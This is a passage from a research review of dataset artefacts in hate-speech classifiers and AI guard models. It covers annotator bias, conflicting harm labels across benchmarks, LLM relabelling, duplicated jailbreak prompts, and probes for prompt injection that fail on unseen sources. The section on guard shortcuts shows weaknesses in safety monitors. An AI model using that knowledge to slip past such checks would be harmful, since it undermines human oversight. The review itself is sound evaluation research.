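The change has at least two possible explanations. An annotator who recognises the dialect may realise that a word is friendly or neutral in that dialect, which would make the new labels more accurate. Annotators may also become reluctant to criticise a tweet if they think its writer is Black, which would change the labels without making them more accurate. Röttger and colleagues note that the prompts reduced the bias but did not definitively eliminate it.

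Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found substantial racial bias in all of them. One classifier was trained on labels from experts, but it still flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. The bias tended to persist when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword.

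These comparisons can't separate the effects of labelling from those of data collection, which can also link a dialect to abuse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that models may learn and amplify such a correlation even from perfect annotations, so better instructions for annotators would not remove bias that comes from collection.

### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked whether labels also depend on what annotators believe. They recruited 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard psychological scale for racist beliefs.

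People who scored higher for racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53). For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was positive but only 0.09. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the posts in African American English.

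White and Black annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, although the researchers had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. Ratings of swearing were associated with other attitudes. Annotators who valued tradition more found swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25.

A second study, closer to ordinary dataset labelling, had 173 annotators rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The dialect posts came from the Founta data, which many developers use to train classifiers.

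Majority voting can enlarge differences between groups of annotators rather than remove them. Suppose 20% of the people in one pool would call a post offensive, and 60% in another. If a developer draws three annotators at random from one of these pools and takes the majority label, the post is labelled "offensive" about 10% of the time with the first pool and 65% with the second. The gap grows from 40 percentage points between the annotators to about 54 between the labels.

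Sap and colleagues also checked whether Perspective's toxicity scores matched some annotators better than others. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who ranked high on a measure of racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of those who ranked low. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

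These studies show associations and don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. Annotators also gave their personal opinions, which is when beliefs can influence ratings most, so detailed guidelines would probably narrow the differences. But Sap and colleagues point out that researchers have found bias against African American English even in some datasets whose annotators used detailed definitions.

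### Disputed labels in guard-model benchmarks

Similar disagreements arise with guard models over what counts as a harmful prompt. HaloGuard is a guard model that checks prompts. Its developers wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies and generated training data from it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how they reviewed 1,420 cases in which the model's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, judging each case against the constitution.

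They classed 731 cases as benchmark mislabels, 648 as guard errors and 41 as controversial. They found the benchmark label wrong in 77% of cases where the guard had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but in only 3% of cases where it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. Correcting the mislabels cut the smaller guard's rate of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

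The developers' explanation is that benchmark annotators err on the side of calling borderline prompts harmful. Some of their examples look like mistakes, such as a harmful label on a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". "Tell me a joke about men" is less clear. It is safe under the HaloGuard constitution, but a benchmark could reasonably have a rule against jokes that stereotype a sex, and its label would then reflect a different convention, not an error. The published counts don't separate annotation errors from differences in convention.

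A difference in conventions could also produce the lopsided split, whichever convention was better. Suppose the constitution permits some kinds of prompt that the benchmarks forbid, but rarely forbids prompts that they permit. A guard that has learned the constitution will pass the prompts it permits. Those that the benchmarks forbid will count as misses, but a review against the constitution will reclassify them all as correct. The same review will reclassify very few of the guard's false alarms.

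The developers had an interest in the result, since each mislabel they found improved their model's score. They also reviewed only the cases where the guard and a benchmark disagreed, so a prompt that both passed still counted as a success even if the constitution forbids it. They describe the corrected scores as conservative, but reviewing the agreements could have lowered them.

Label conventions can differ widely between safety classifiers. HaloGuard scores a crude insult aimed at the chatbot near zero because it contains no harmful request, while a toxicity classifier should flag the same sentence. Merging toxic comments and harmful requests under one "unsafe" label would therefore combine two different tasks.

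### Qwen3Guard's middle category

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be disputed by the makers of different applications. Users can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe. Qwen presents this design as a way to handle "differing dataset standards", which guards with only two labels struggle to satisfy.

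Few of the team's training examples had the new "controversial" label at first. The team had noticed that a guard becomes more permissive when its training data contains a larger share of safe examples, and they used this effect to label more texts. They split their data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. They then ran both models on the other half and labelled a text controversial when the two models classified it differently. They swapped the halves and repeated the process to label the whole dataset.

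This procedure finds texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but real policies don't always differ on those texts. A single switch also moves the boundary for every topic at once, so a platform that is relaxed about swearing but strict about weapons would need another solution.

The best mode varies by benchmark, as these F1 scores for the largest version show:

| Prompt benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
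|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardMix test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |

No fixed setting suits both ToxicChat and Aegis, as we would expect if their annotators used different thresholds for harm. However, the best setting also depends on the share of harmful prompts. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so extra flags can't reduce its score. On a benchmark with few harmful prompts, extra flags produce many false alarms and reduce F1 sharply. Loose mode, which flags fewer prompts, could therefore score higher there even if every benchmark used the same labelling rule.

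### How conflicting conventions create a shortcut

When merged datasets use different rules for what counts as harmful, the source of a borderline text can predict its label better than its content does. Suppose a developer merges datasets A and B, each made up of 400 plainly harmful prompts, 400 plainly harmless ones and 200 borderline ones, such as requests for insulting jokes. A's annotators followed a permissive rule and labelled 10% of the borderline prompts harmful, while B's followed a strict rule and labelled 90% of them harmful. Every label is correct under its own dataset's rule. The prompts in B all end with a full stop and the prompts in A never do, so the punctuation identifies the source.

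A classifier that ignores the full stop can get the 1,600 plain prompts right. If the 400 borderline prompts in A and B are otherwise alike, it also gets about half of those right, for a total of about 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. If it uses the full stop to decide the borderline prompts, it gets 360 of them right, and its total rises to 98%. Training therefore favours using the full stop, although it has nothing to do with harm.

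Suppose a chatbot company with the permissive rule uses this classifier, and half of its users end their prompts with a full stop. Out of 200 borderline prompts, the classifier flags the 100 that end with a full stop, 90 of which are harmless under the company's rule. It also misses 10 harmful prompts among the other 100. It still classifies obvious cases correctly, so a test made up only of those would not reveal the problem.

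Simple word counts would also understate the link between full stops and harmfulness in borderline prompts. Across the merged data, 58% of the prompts with a full stop are harmful, compared with 90% of the borderline prompts with one. The data contains no labelling errors, so correcting labels would not remove this link.

In real data, many small features could serve as cues in the way the full stop did, and *When Benchmarks Lie* found that models can recognise sources easily. The largest version of Qwen3Guard averages about 86 across the seven benchmarks in either mode. The Qwen team's headline figure of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A guard that recognised the benchmark and adjusted its strictness to match could therefore gain about four points without judging harm any better.

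This shows that a reward exists, but not that guards have learned the behaviour that earns it. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, states that guards with fixed policies often learn shortcuts between surface patterns and labels. The team tries to prevent this by editing the policy that accompanies a text and recomputing the label, so that the same text can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. SingGuard averaged 74.2% accuracy on tests with changing rules, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. The two models differ in much more than this training data, so the comparison can't show whether conflicting conventions had caused a shortcut.

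A direct test would need texts that annotators had labelled under both a strict and a permissive rule. Researchers could train one classifier on strict labels for texts with a harmless mark and permissive labels for texts without it, and another on the same texts with labels from a single rule. They could then add the mark to new borderline texts, or remove it, and count how often each classifier changed its decision. If only the classifier trained on conflicting rules responded to the mark, the conflict would be the cause.

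### Relabelling with language models

Developers can avoid the conflict by relabelling every source under one rule. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. The team reduced the datasets' categories to a shared list of 15, because simply translating the old labels would have introduced mismatches. Three language models from different companies then labelled every sample. The team accepted their labels when all three agreed on both the safety label and the categories.

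Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but models alone labelled 20,133 of its 32,460 samples, or about 62%. Trained human annotators decided the other 12,327 using written definitions and examples. That 38% doesn't measure how often the models disagreed about safety, because they could agree that a text was unsafe and still choose different categories.

Relabelling datasets under a shared rule didn't make guards reliable on new sources. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several guards on seven of the relabelled datasets and tested them on the two they left out, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.3 on new samples from the training sources but 36.9 on the two left-out datasets. Unsafe samples were rarer in the left-out datasets, which lowers F1 by itself. But the published scores imply that the guard caught at least 84% of unsafe samples from the training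 sources and at most about 35% from the new ones, and rarity doesn't explain that difference. If the relabelling worked, conflicting label conventions can't explain most of it either. The new sources may contain different kinds of harm, or the guard may have relied on cues that they lack.

It is also unclear whose labelling rule models apply when they relabel data. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to review 48,218 labelled texts and changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 the other way. They work for a company that develops guard models, and they see the changes mainly as corrections of false alarms because they had found that many of the original labels depended on keywords.

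That could be right, but Gemini would produce the same pattern if it were more permissive than the original annotators. The team checked samples of Gemini's proposed changes by hand, which may have encouraged them to accept its reasoning. A stronger check would be to give people the written rule and a random sample of changed and unchanged texts, without showing them either label.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, found that three guard models often disagreed about the same prompts and replies, and they warn against relying on a single model. They assigned each combination of the models' verdicts to one of five risk levels, based on how often that combination occurred with an "unsafe" label in two existing datasets. The scale may therefore carry over those datasets' labelling conventions. When human annotators compared pairs of texts from different levels, they agreed with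 the scale's order 71% of the time, called 18% of pairs ties and ranked the rest in the opposite order.

Voting can also mislead when three models share a tendency, because their agreement makes it look like a fact about the texts. The SingGuard team kept a relabelled text only when the models' judgements were consistent. This reduces noise, but it also removes some of the borderline texts that are most useful for training a guard.

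Relabelling by models can therefore remove the conflict between sources, but the labels still depend on a convention. If one model relabels everything, its own threshold for harm replaces the old ones wherever the written rule leaves room for judgement. This still reduces shortcuts, because the source of a borderline text no longer indicates which rule was used to label it, although the share of harmful texts may still differ between sources.

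Relabelling can also introduce a new artefact. If the relabelling model flags an alarming word regardless of context, it will make the same mistake with that word in every dataset it labels. A classifier trained on those labels could learn the mistake and still score well on a dataset left out of training, because the same model labelled that dataset too.

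## Counts of surface cues in toxicity and jailbreak datasets

The way examples are collected or labelled can make a word more common among the "harmful" ones than its meaning justifies. Researchers can find such imbalances by counting words in the dataset, without training a classifier. They first did this with toxic comments and later with the harmful requests that developers use to test chatbots and guard models.

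### Identity terms in toxic comments

Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

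The team listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each term appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The table shows some of their figures. The last column estimates how many of the comments with each term were toxic, assuming 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the team's test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share toxic, given the term |
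|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Of these terms, only "gay" appeared mostly in toxic comments, and several terms were hardly skewed. The figures for the rarest terms are unreliable. "Bisexual" appeared in roughly 38 comments, of which about one was toxic, so one more toxic comment would have doubled the estimated toxic share.

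The imbalance for "gay" may reflect actual usage on Wikipedia, since abusers often use the word as an insult. The word is still a spurious cue in Eisenstein's sense, because replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" leaves the sentence just as harmless.

Dixon and colleagues also found that toxic comments tended to be short, so they controlled for length when they tested whether the imbalance affected the classifier. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, so that comments containing the most skewed terms were no more likely to be toxic than other comments of similar length. They then scored the classifier on template sentences, half of them toxic, with different identity terms filled in. The average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. The improvement is small, but it suggests that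 the imbalance caused some of the errors.

Counting terms from a fixed list misses comments that refer to a group using words not on the list. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes a later dataset of nearly 2 million comments. For 450,000 of them, annotators recorded which identities the text referred to.

### Search terms, topics and authors

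Searching for particular topics or terms can create much stranger associations. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six datasets of online posts. Three combine a random sample with added posts that were likely to be abusive. The other three come from searches for topics or terms that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each dataset and checked how many of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words.

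| Dataset | Collection | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with a listed word | F1, averaged over both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Boosted random sample | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Boosted random sample | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Boosted random sample | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Targeted search | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Targeted search | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
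| Kumar | Targeted search | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Abuse without abusive words, such as sarcasm or a negative stereotype, should be harder to detect, and the classifier's F1 mostly falls as it becomes more common. The Waseem dataset of 16,165 tweets is the exception. Fewer of its abusive posts contain a listed word than in the Warner dataset, but F1 is almost nine points higher.

To explain this, Wiegand and colleagues measured the association between each word and the "abusive" label. This kind of audit has three steps:

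1. Count how many texts with each label contain each word.
2. Rank the words by a measure of association, here pointwise mutual information.
3. Read the top of the list and pick out the words that have no obvious connection with harm.

In the Founta data, the ten words most predictive of abuse were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem data, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because the dataset contained many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. The other targeted datasets had similar problems. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words in the Warner data because of posts claiming that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that dataset were in abusive posts. In the Kumar data, common Arabic names predicted abuse.

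Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport" and ran the Waseem classifier on them. It flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were false positives. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the word list alone, because it shows the classifier failing on ordinary uses of the words.

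In another experiment, they removed 25 topic words from the Waseem data before training and testing, and F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 terms that the collectors had used as search queries lowered it to 76.3. The query terms were associated with the labels: "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. These drops probably understate the effect of the topic, because other topic words remained in the data.

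Most of the abusive tweets in the Waseem dataset also came from very few authors. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could find nearly all the racist tweets by detecting that account's usual subjects or phrases, without learning to recognise racism. Two other research teams reported good results from giving classifiers information about the author, but they had tested their methods only on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts from each author.

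The six datasets also differ in their sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collection method. Garg and colleagues describe a follow-up study of different sampling strategies on a single dataset. Its results were broadly consistent with the earlier ones, but it found that the source of the text mattered more than the sampling strategy.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, compared hate speech data from several platforms and separated identity terms from other misleading words. They propose that dataset makers publish an "artifacts statement" that lists the words most strongly associated with each label, explains how those words were found and defines the labels. A developer could then check for terms like "football" before training on the data.

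### How much profanity predicts

In the Davidson tweets, almost all the information a model could use to predict the label was in the offensive words. *Data Checklist* (2024) measured this by hiding the rest of each tweet and testing how well a model predicted the label from those words alone.

The researchers consider this partly desirable, because profanity should help identify some hate speech. They therefore propose one test to check that profanity is useful and another to check that it isn't enough by itself. The Davidson data would pass the first and come close to failing the second.

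*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) scores individual words in the same tweets by how much they help a model identify each label. The highest-scoring words for hate speech and offensive language are slurs and insults. For tweets that are neither, the top word is "lame", which scores 4.43, compared with 0.65 for "clothes". Since "lame" is a mild insult, its high score for this label is probably a quirk of the dataset.

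### Tracing a prediction back to its causes

Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for less obvious cues in the Davidson tweets. They sampled 5,000 of the roughly 25,000 tweets to train a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, and examined its decisions with two kinds of attribution.

Feature attribution estimates how much each word affected a prediction. The simplest version calculates a gradient, which is how fast the classifier's output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. A word with a large gradient gets a high importance score. Feature attribution can only highlight words in the classifier's input.

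Instance attribution estimates which training examples influenced a prediction. Measuring this directly would mean removing each training tweet in turn and retraining the classifier to see how its prediction changes, which would require training 5,000 classifiers. Influence functions avoid retraining by approximating the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight. They still need a lot of computing, so the team used substitutes that need less, one of which looks for training tweets that the classifier represents similarly to the test tweet. These methods list whole tweets, and the researcher has to work out what makes them influential.

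Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two methods by finding the influential training examples and then highlighting the tokens that make them influential. They illustrate this with a classifier that wrongly flags "yo! that's sick". Instance attribution might retrieve "shut up!" from the training data, and the combined method would highlight its exclamation mark. A researcher could then suspect that the classifier treats exclamation marks as a sign of toxicity.

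Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of test texts, preferably difficult ones.
2. Apply the attribution methods to the classifier's predictions on those texts.
3. List the words that repeatedly receive high scores, or read the highlighted examples to find broader patterns.
4. Change the suspected cues in the texts and see whether the predictions change.

The tweet analysis covered tweets that the classifier got wrong and excluded words from the hate speech lexicon, since those are real signs of toxicity. Feature attribution ranked the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&" highest, while the combined method ranked "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" highest. Reading the influential tweets without highlighting any words revealed nothing obvious.

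To check these results, the team replaced each suspected token with a blank. Hiding "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "the" 12.7%, "@" 10.5% and "!" 7.6%. Hiding a random token changed only 1.8% on average, so the classifier depended much more on the suspected tokens than on a typical one.

Some of these tokens are relevant, though. "White trash" is an insult, and hiding "white" removes half of it. "You" can show that an insult is aimed at someone, and "@" often marks a tweet addressed to another user. The results for "the" and the colon are harder to justify. The published percentages combine changes from toxic to harmless with changes in the other direction, so they don't show that every token made a tweet look more toxic.

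Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that two counting methods, including Gardner and colleagues' z test, also ranked "is", "the", "trash" and the full stop highly. This is weaker confirmation than it seems. Davidson and colleagues report that 76% of their tweets were offensive and 5% were hate speech, together about 83% of the tweets with a majority label. If the z test compares each word with an even split between toxic and harmless tweets, any common word will score highly. A word that appears in 1,000 tweets, 83% of them toxic, would get a z of about 21 even though it appears at the same rate in toxic and harmless tweets.

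The team also tested how well people could find cues with each method. They inserted artificial cues into film reviews and showed nine graduate students ten reviews that a classifier had misclassified. The students identified 3.7% of the cues with instance attribution alone, and most gave up early. They found 31.6% with feature attribution and 47.0% with the combined method. The students knew there were cues to find, so an auditor working on a real dataset might miss even more.

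### Near-duplicates in harmful requests

Another concern is that many prompts in datasets of harmful requests repeat the same wording. A search for duplicates usually begins with exact copies. A program then compares the texts again after removing trivial differences, such as spacing, and may finally look for texts that are merely similar.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) shows what the first two steps can find. It collects malicious "skills", packages of instructions that AI agents can load. Its 8,414 records contained only 7,562 distinct texts, and one text appeared 54 times. Ignoring trivial differences removed only 23 more texts. The paper also groups skills with similar structures, but doesn't treat skills in the same group as the same attack.

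Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, searched AdvBench and HarmBench for similar prompts. They scored the similarity of each pair of prompts and counted a prompt as duplicated if it was similar enough to at least one other. The 520 prompts in AdvBench form 134,940 pairs. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers decide that existing datasets are inadequate. The table includes one figure from *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026), a Labelbox blog post about the audit.

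| Minimum similarity | AdvBench prompts with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 89% |
| 0.90 | Over 70% |
| 0.95 | Over 45% |
| 0.99 | Over 11% |

The result depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no agreed value. Golchin and Wetter therefore made the same comparison with GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 6% of an equally large GSM8K sample had a near-duplicate. HarmBench was much less repetitive than AdvBench, with 16% duplicated at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

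Maths problems are a convenient but imperfect baseline because they usually contain a short story with its own names and numbers, while harmful requests are often a single sentence with a standard opening. A set of short, harmless instructions would be a fairer comparison. The percentages also don't measure how many prompts are redundant. If 100 prompts form 50 matching pairs, all 100 have a near-duplicate, but removing the repetition would still leave 50.

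Other researchers have found repetition in AdvBench. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the 520 prompts contain "bomb" and describes them as slight variations on asking how to build one. In the researchers' own dataset, RefusalBench, only 7 of 783 prompts contain the word. These researchers were also promoting an alternative, but anyone can check the count with a text search. In the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially, and another said the same about harmful actions in BeaverTails.

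The way AdvBench was made probably explains much of this. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes repeatedly showing a language model five examples from a small handwritten set and asking for ten more. The same few examples therefore appeared in many prompts, which made the model likely to imitate their wording.

Mazeika and colleagues describe all 510 HarmBench requests as unique. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the audit, because two requests with nearly the same wording can concern different crimes and so count as unique behaviours. Counting behaviours is useful for checking whether a dataset covers enough types of harm, but wording matters more for shortcuts, because a classifier could learn a sentence pattern that the two requests share.

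Near-duplicates can make test results look better because a classifier could score well by remembering wording from the training set. Suppose a dataset has 100 different requests, each in five almost identical versions, and a developer randomly puts 80% of the 500 prompts in the training set. For any prompt in the test set, there is more than a 99% chance that at least one of its other versions is in the training set.

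The results also look more precise than they are. If a guard model catches 90% of 500 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If the 500 prompts are instead five versions each of 100 requests, and the model makes the same decision on all five versions, there are only 100 independent results and the margin is about 5.9 points. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, which is often too few to compare systems reliably even without duplicates.

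### Alarming words in harmful requests

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many were openly alarming, such as "steal", "hack", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely use such language because it would alert a safety system.

The audit supports the claim that these phrases are common in the two datasets, but it has no comparable count for real attacks. It also can't show that the phrases are spurious cues. Asking how to do something "without getting caught" is good evidence of bad intent, however the data were collected. Phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "tutorial", which were common enough to appear in the audit's lists, are more doubtful cues because people also ask for tutorials on cooking and spreadsheets.

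Neither dataset contains harmless prompts, so how well such a word predicts harm depends on the ones a developer adds. "Tutorial" will predict harm if it is rare in the added prompts, but not if it is as common there as in the harmful ones. Counting words in AdvBench alone can't distinguish these cases.

### Why a count cannot identify a shortcut

Classifiers trained on the same dataset can learn different rules, so counting a cue in the dataset can't show whether a particular classifier relies on it. Suppose 95 of 100 tweets containing "football" are abusive, and each of those 95 also contains an insult, while the other five contain none. A classifier that flags "football" gets 95 tweets right, and one that flags insults gets all 100 right. The count is the same for both, but only the first classifier uses the shortcut. Wiegand and colleagues found that their classifier had relied on the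 topic by running it on new football tweets.

Counting single words can also miss a shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a possible example in a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. When they changed questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did. The classifier may have been responding to the questions' form rather than their meaning. That form wasn't associated with either answer across the dataset, so a table of word counts would not have shown it.

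## Tests on datasets left out of training

A word count covers only the cues that an auditor thinks to look for. Researchers can detect others by testing a classifier on a dataset from a source left out of its training. If the classifier relied on cues specific to its training sources, its score should fall, whatever those cues were.

### How a random split hides shortcuts

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample of the data they collected. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five equal parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every source contributes to both training and testing, so a cue that predicts the label in training predicts it about as well in the test.

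Suppose a developer merges three datasets of 1,000 texts each: harmless business emails, attacks typed into a chatbot, and emails with an attack planted in them. The planted emails all come from made-up senders at "example.com". A classifier can learn to flag any email from "example.com" and any text that isn't an email, and to pass the rest. It would then label all 600 texts in a random test set correctly without having learned to recognise attacks.

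In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. If the developer leaves out the planted emails, every email in the training data is harmless, so the classifier may learn that emails are always harmless and miss all 1,000 attacks.

### Shared authors in hate speech data

Hate speech researchers encountered this problem several years earlier. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two methods with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem tweets. Both had let test data leak into training. One computed its word features from the whole dataset. The other tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so with 15% of the data in the test set, each of those tweets had about a 38% chance (1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³) of appearing in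 both the training and test sets. After Arango and colleagues fixed these errors, F1 averaged over the labels fell to 73% and 80%.

Even a correct random split put tweets by the same users in both the training and test sets, and a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets in this dataset. The team calculated that a rule recognising only the most prolific sexist account and the most prolific racist account would reach an F1 of 87%. When they kept all of each user's tweets in the same set and classified tweets only as hateful or not, the two methods scored 44% and 35%. Both scored about 47% on tweets from another dataset, SemEval 2019.

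The team then limited each author to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data. On the SemEval tweets, F1 for the hateful label rose from about 21% to 53% for one method and 62% for the other. But F1 for harmless tweets fell from about 73% to 50% and 46%, because the retrained classifiers flagged far more tweets, both hateful and harmless. The average over the two labels rose by only 4 and 7 points, and some of that gain may have come from the added data rather than the limit on tweets per author.

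When hate speech classifiers are tested on datasets they weren't trained on, the drop in their scores varies widely. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a comparison of four datasets in which F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), a model trained on one sexism dataset scored 87% on that dataset and 52% on another.

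### The gap for activation probes

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the AI security company Zenity, applies the test to activation probes that detect malicious prompts. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and instructions. For this test, Fomin merged a small dataset of password-extraction attempts into a much larger one, Mosscap, then left out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

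He recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message in each prompt and trained a linear probe on them. He compared five-fold cross-validation with the leave-one-dataset-out test on four models.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
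| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the probe ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation. With datasets left out of training, it did so in about 88 of every 1,000, 22 times as many. Random scoring would get 500 wrong, so the probe kept about 83% of its advantage over chance, and most of what it learned about malicious prompts carried over to new sources.

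Results varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a source used in training with its accuracy on a source left out of training.

| Dataset | Content | Familiar source | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, instruction hijacking and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
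| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Instruction overrides and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so small differences mean little. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its 80.2% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The jayavibhav result is clearer, with the error rate rising from 5.5% to 30.9%. On SafeGuard, the probe did almost as well without any training examples from the dataset, perhaps because other sources contain similar prompts.

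All the Enron emails are harmless. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them after training on other Enron emails, and 17.4% after training without any. The remaining email sources may explain the difference. LLMail contains only attacks, and 95% of the prompts in BIPIA, which is partly emails, are attacks. Without the Enron emails, the email format would therefore predict the label "malicious".

Datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap. Fomin repeated the comparison on the datasets with both labels, excluding BIPIA because almost all its examples are attacks. Average accuracy on the other five was 12.5 points lower when he left them out of training. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All the copies were harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets, so a probe could have been tested on some harmless prompts that were also in its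 training data. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

The result for a dataset also depends on the model and on the token position where the probe reads it. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. With HarmBench left out, the Llama probe caught 43% of the harmful requests when it read the end of the user's message and 65% at the last token of the whole input, a few tokens later. A low score on a left-out dataset is therefore weak evidence about the dataset itself.

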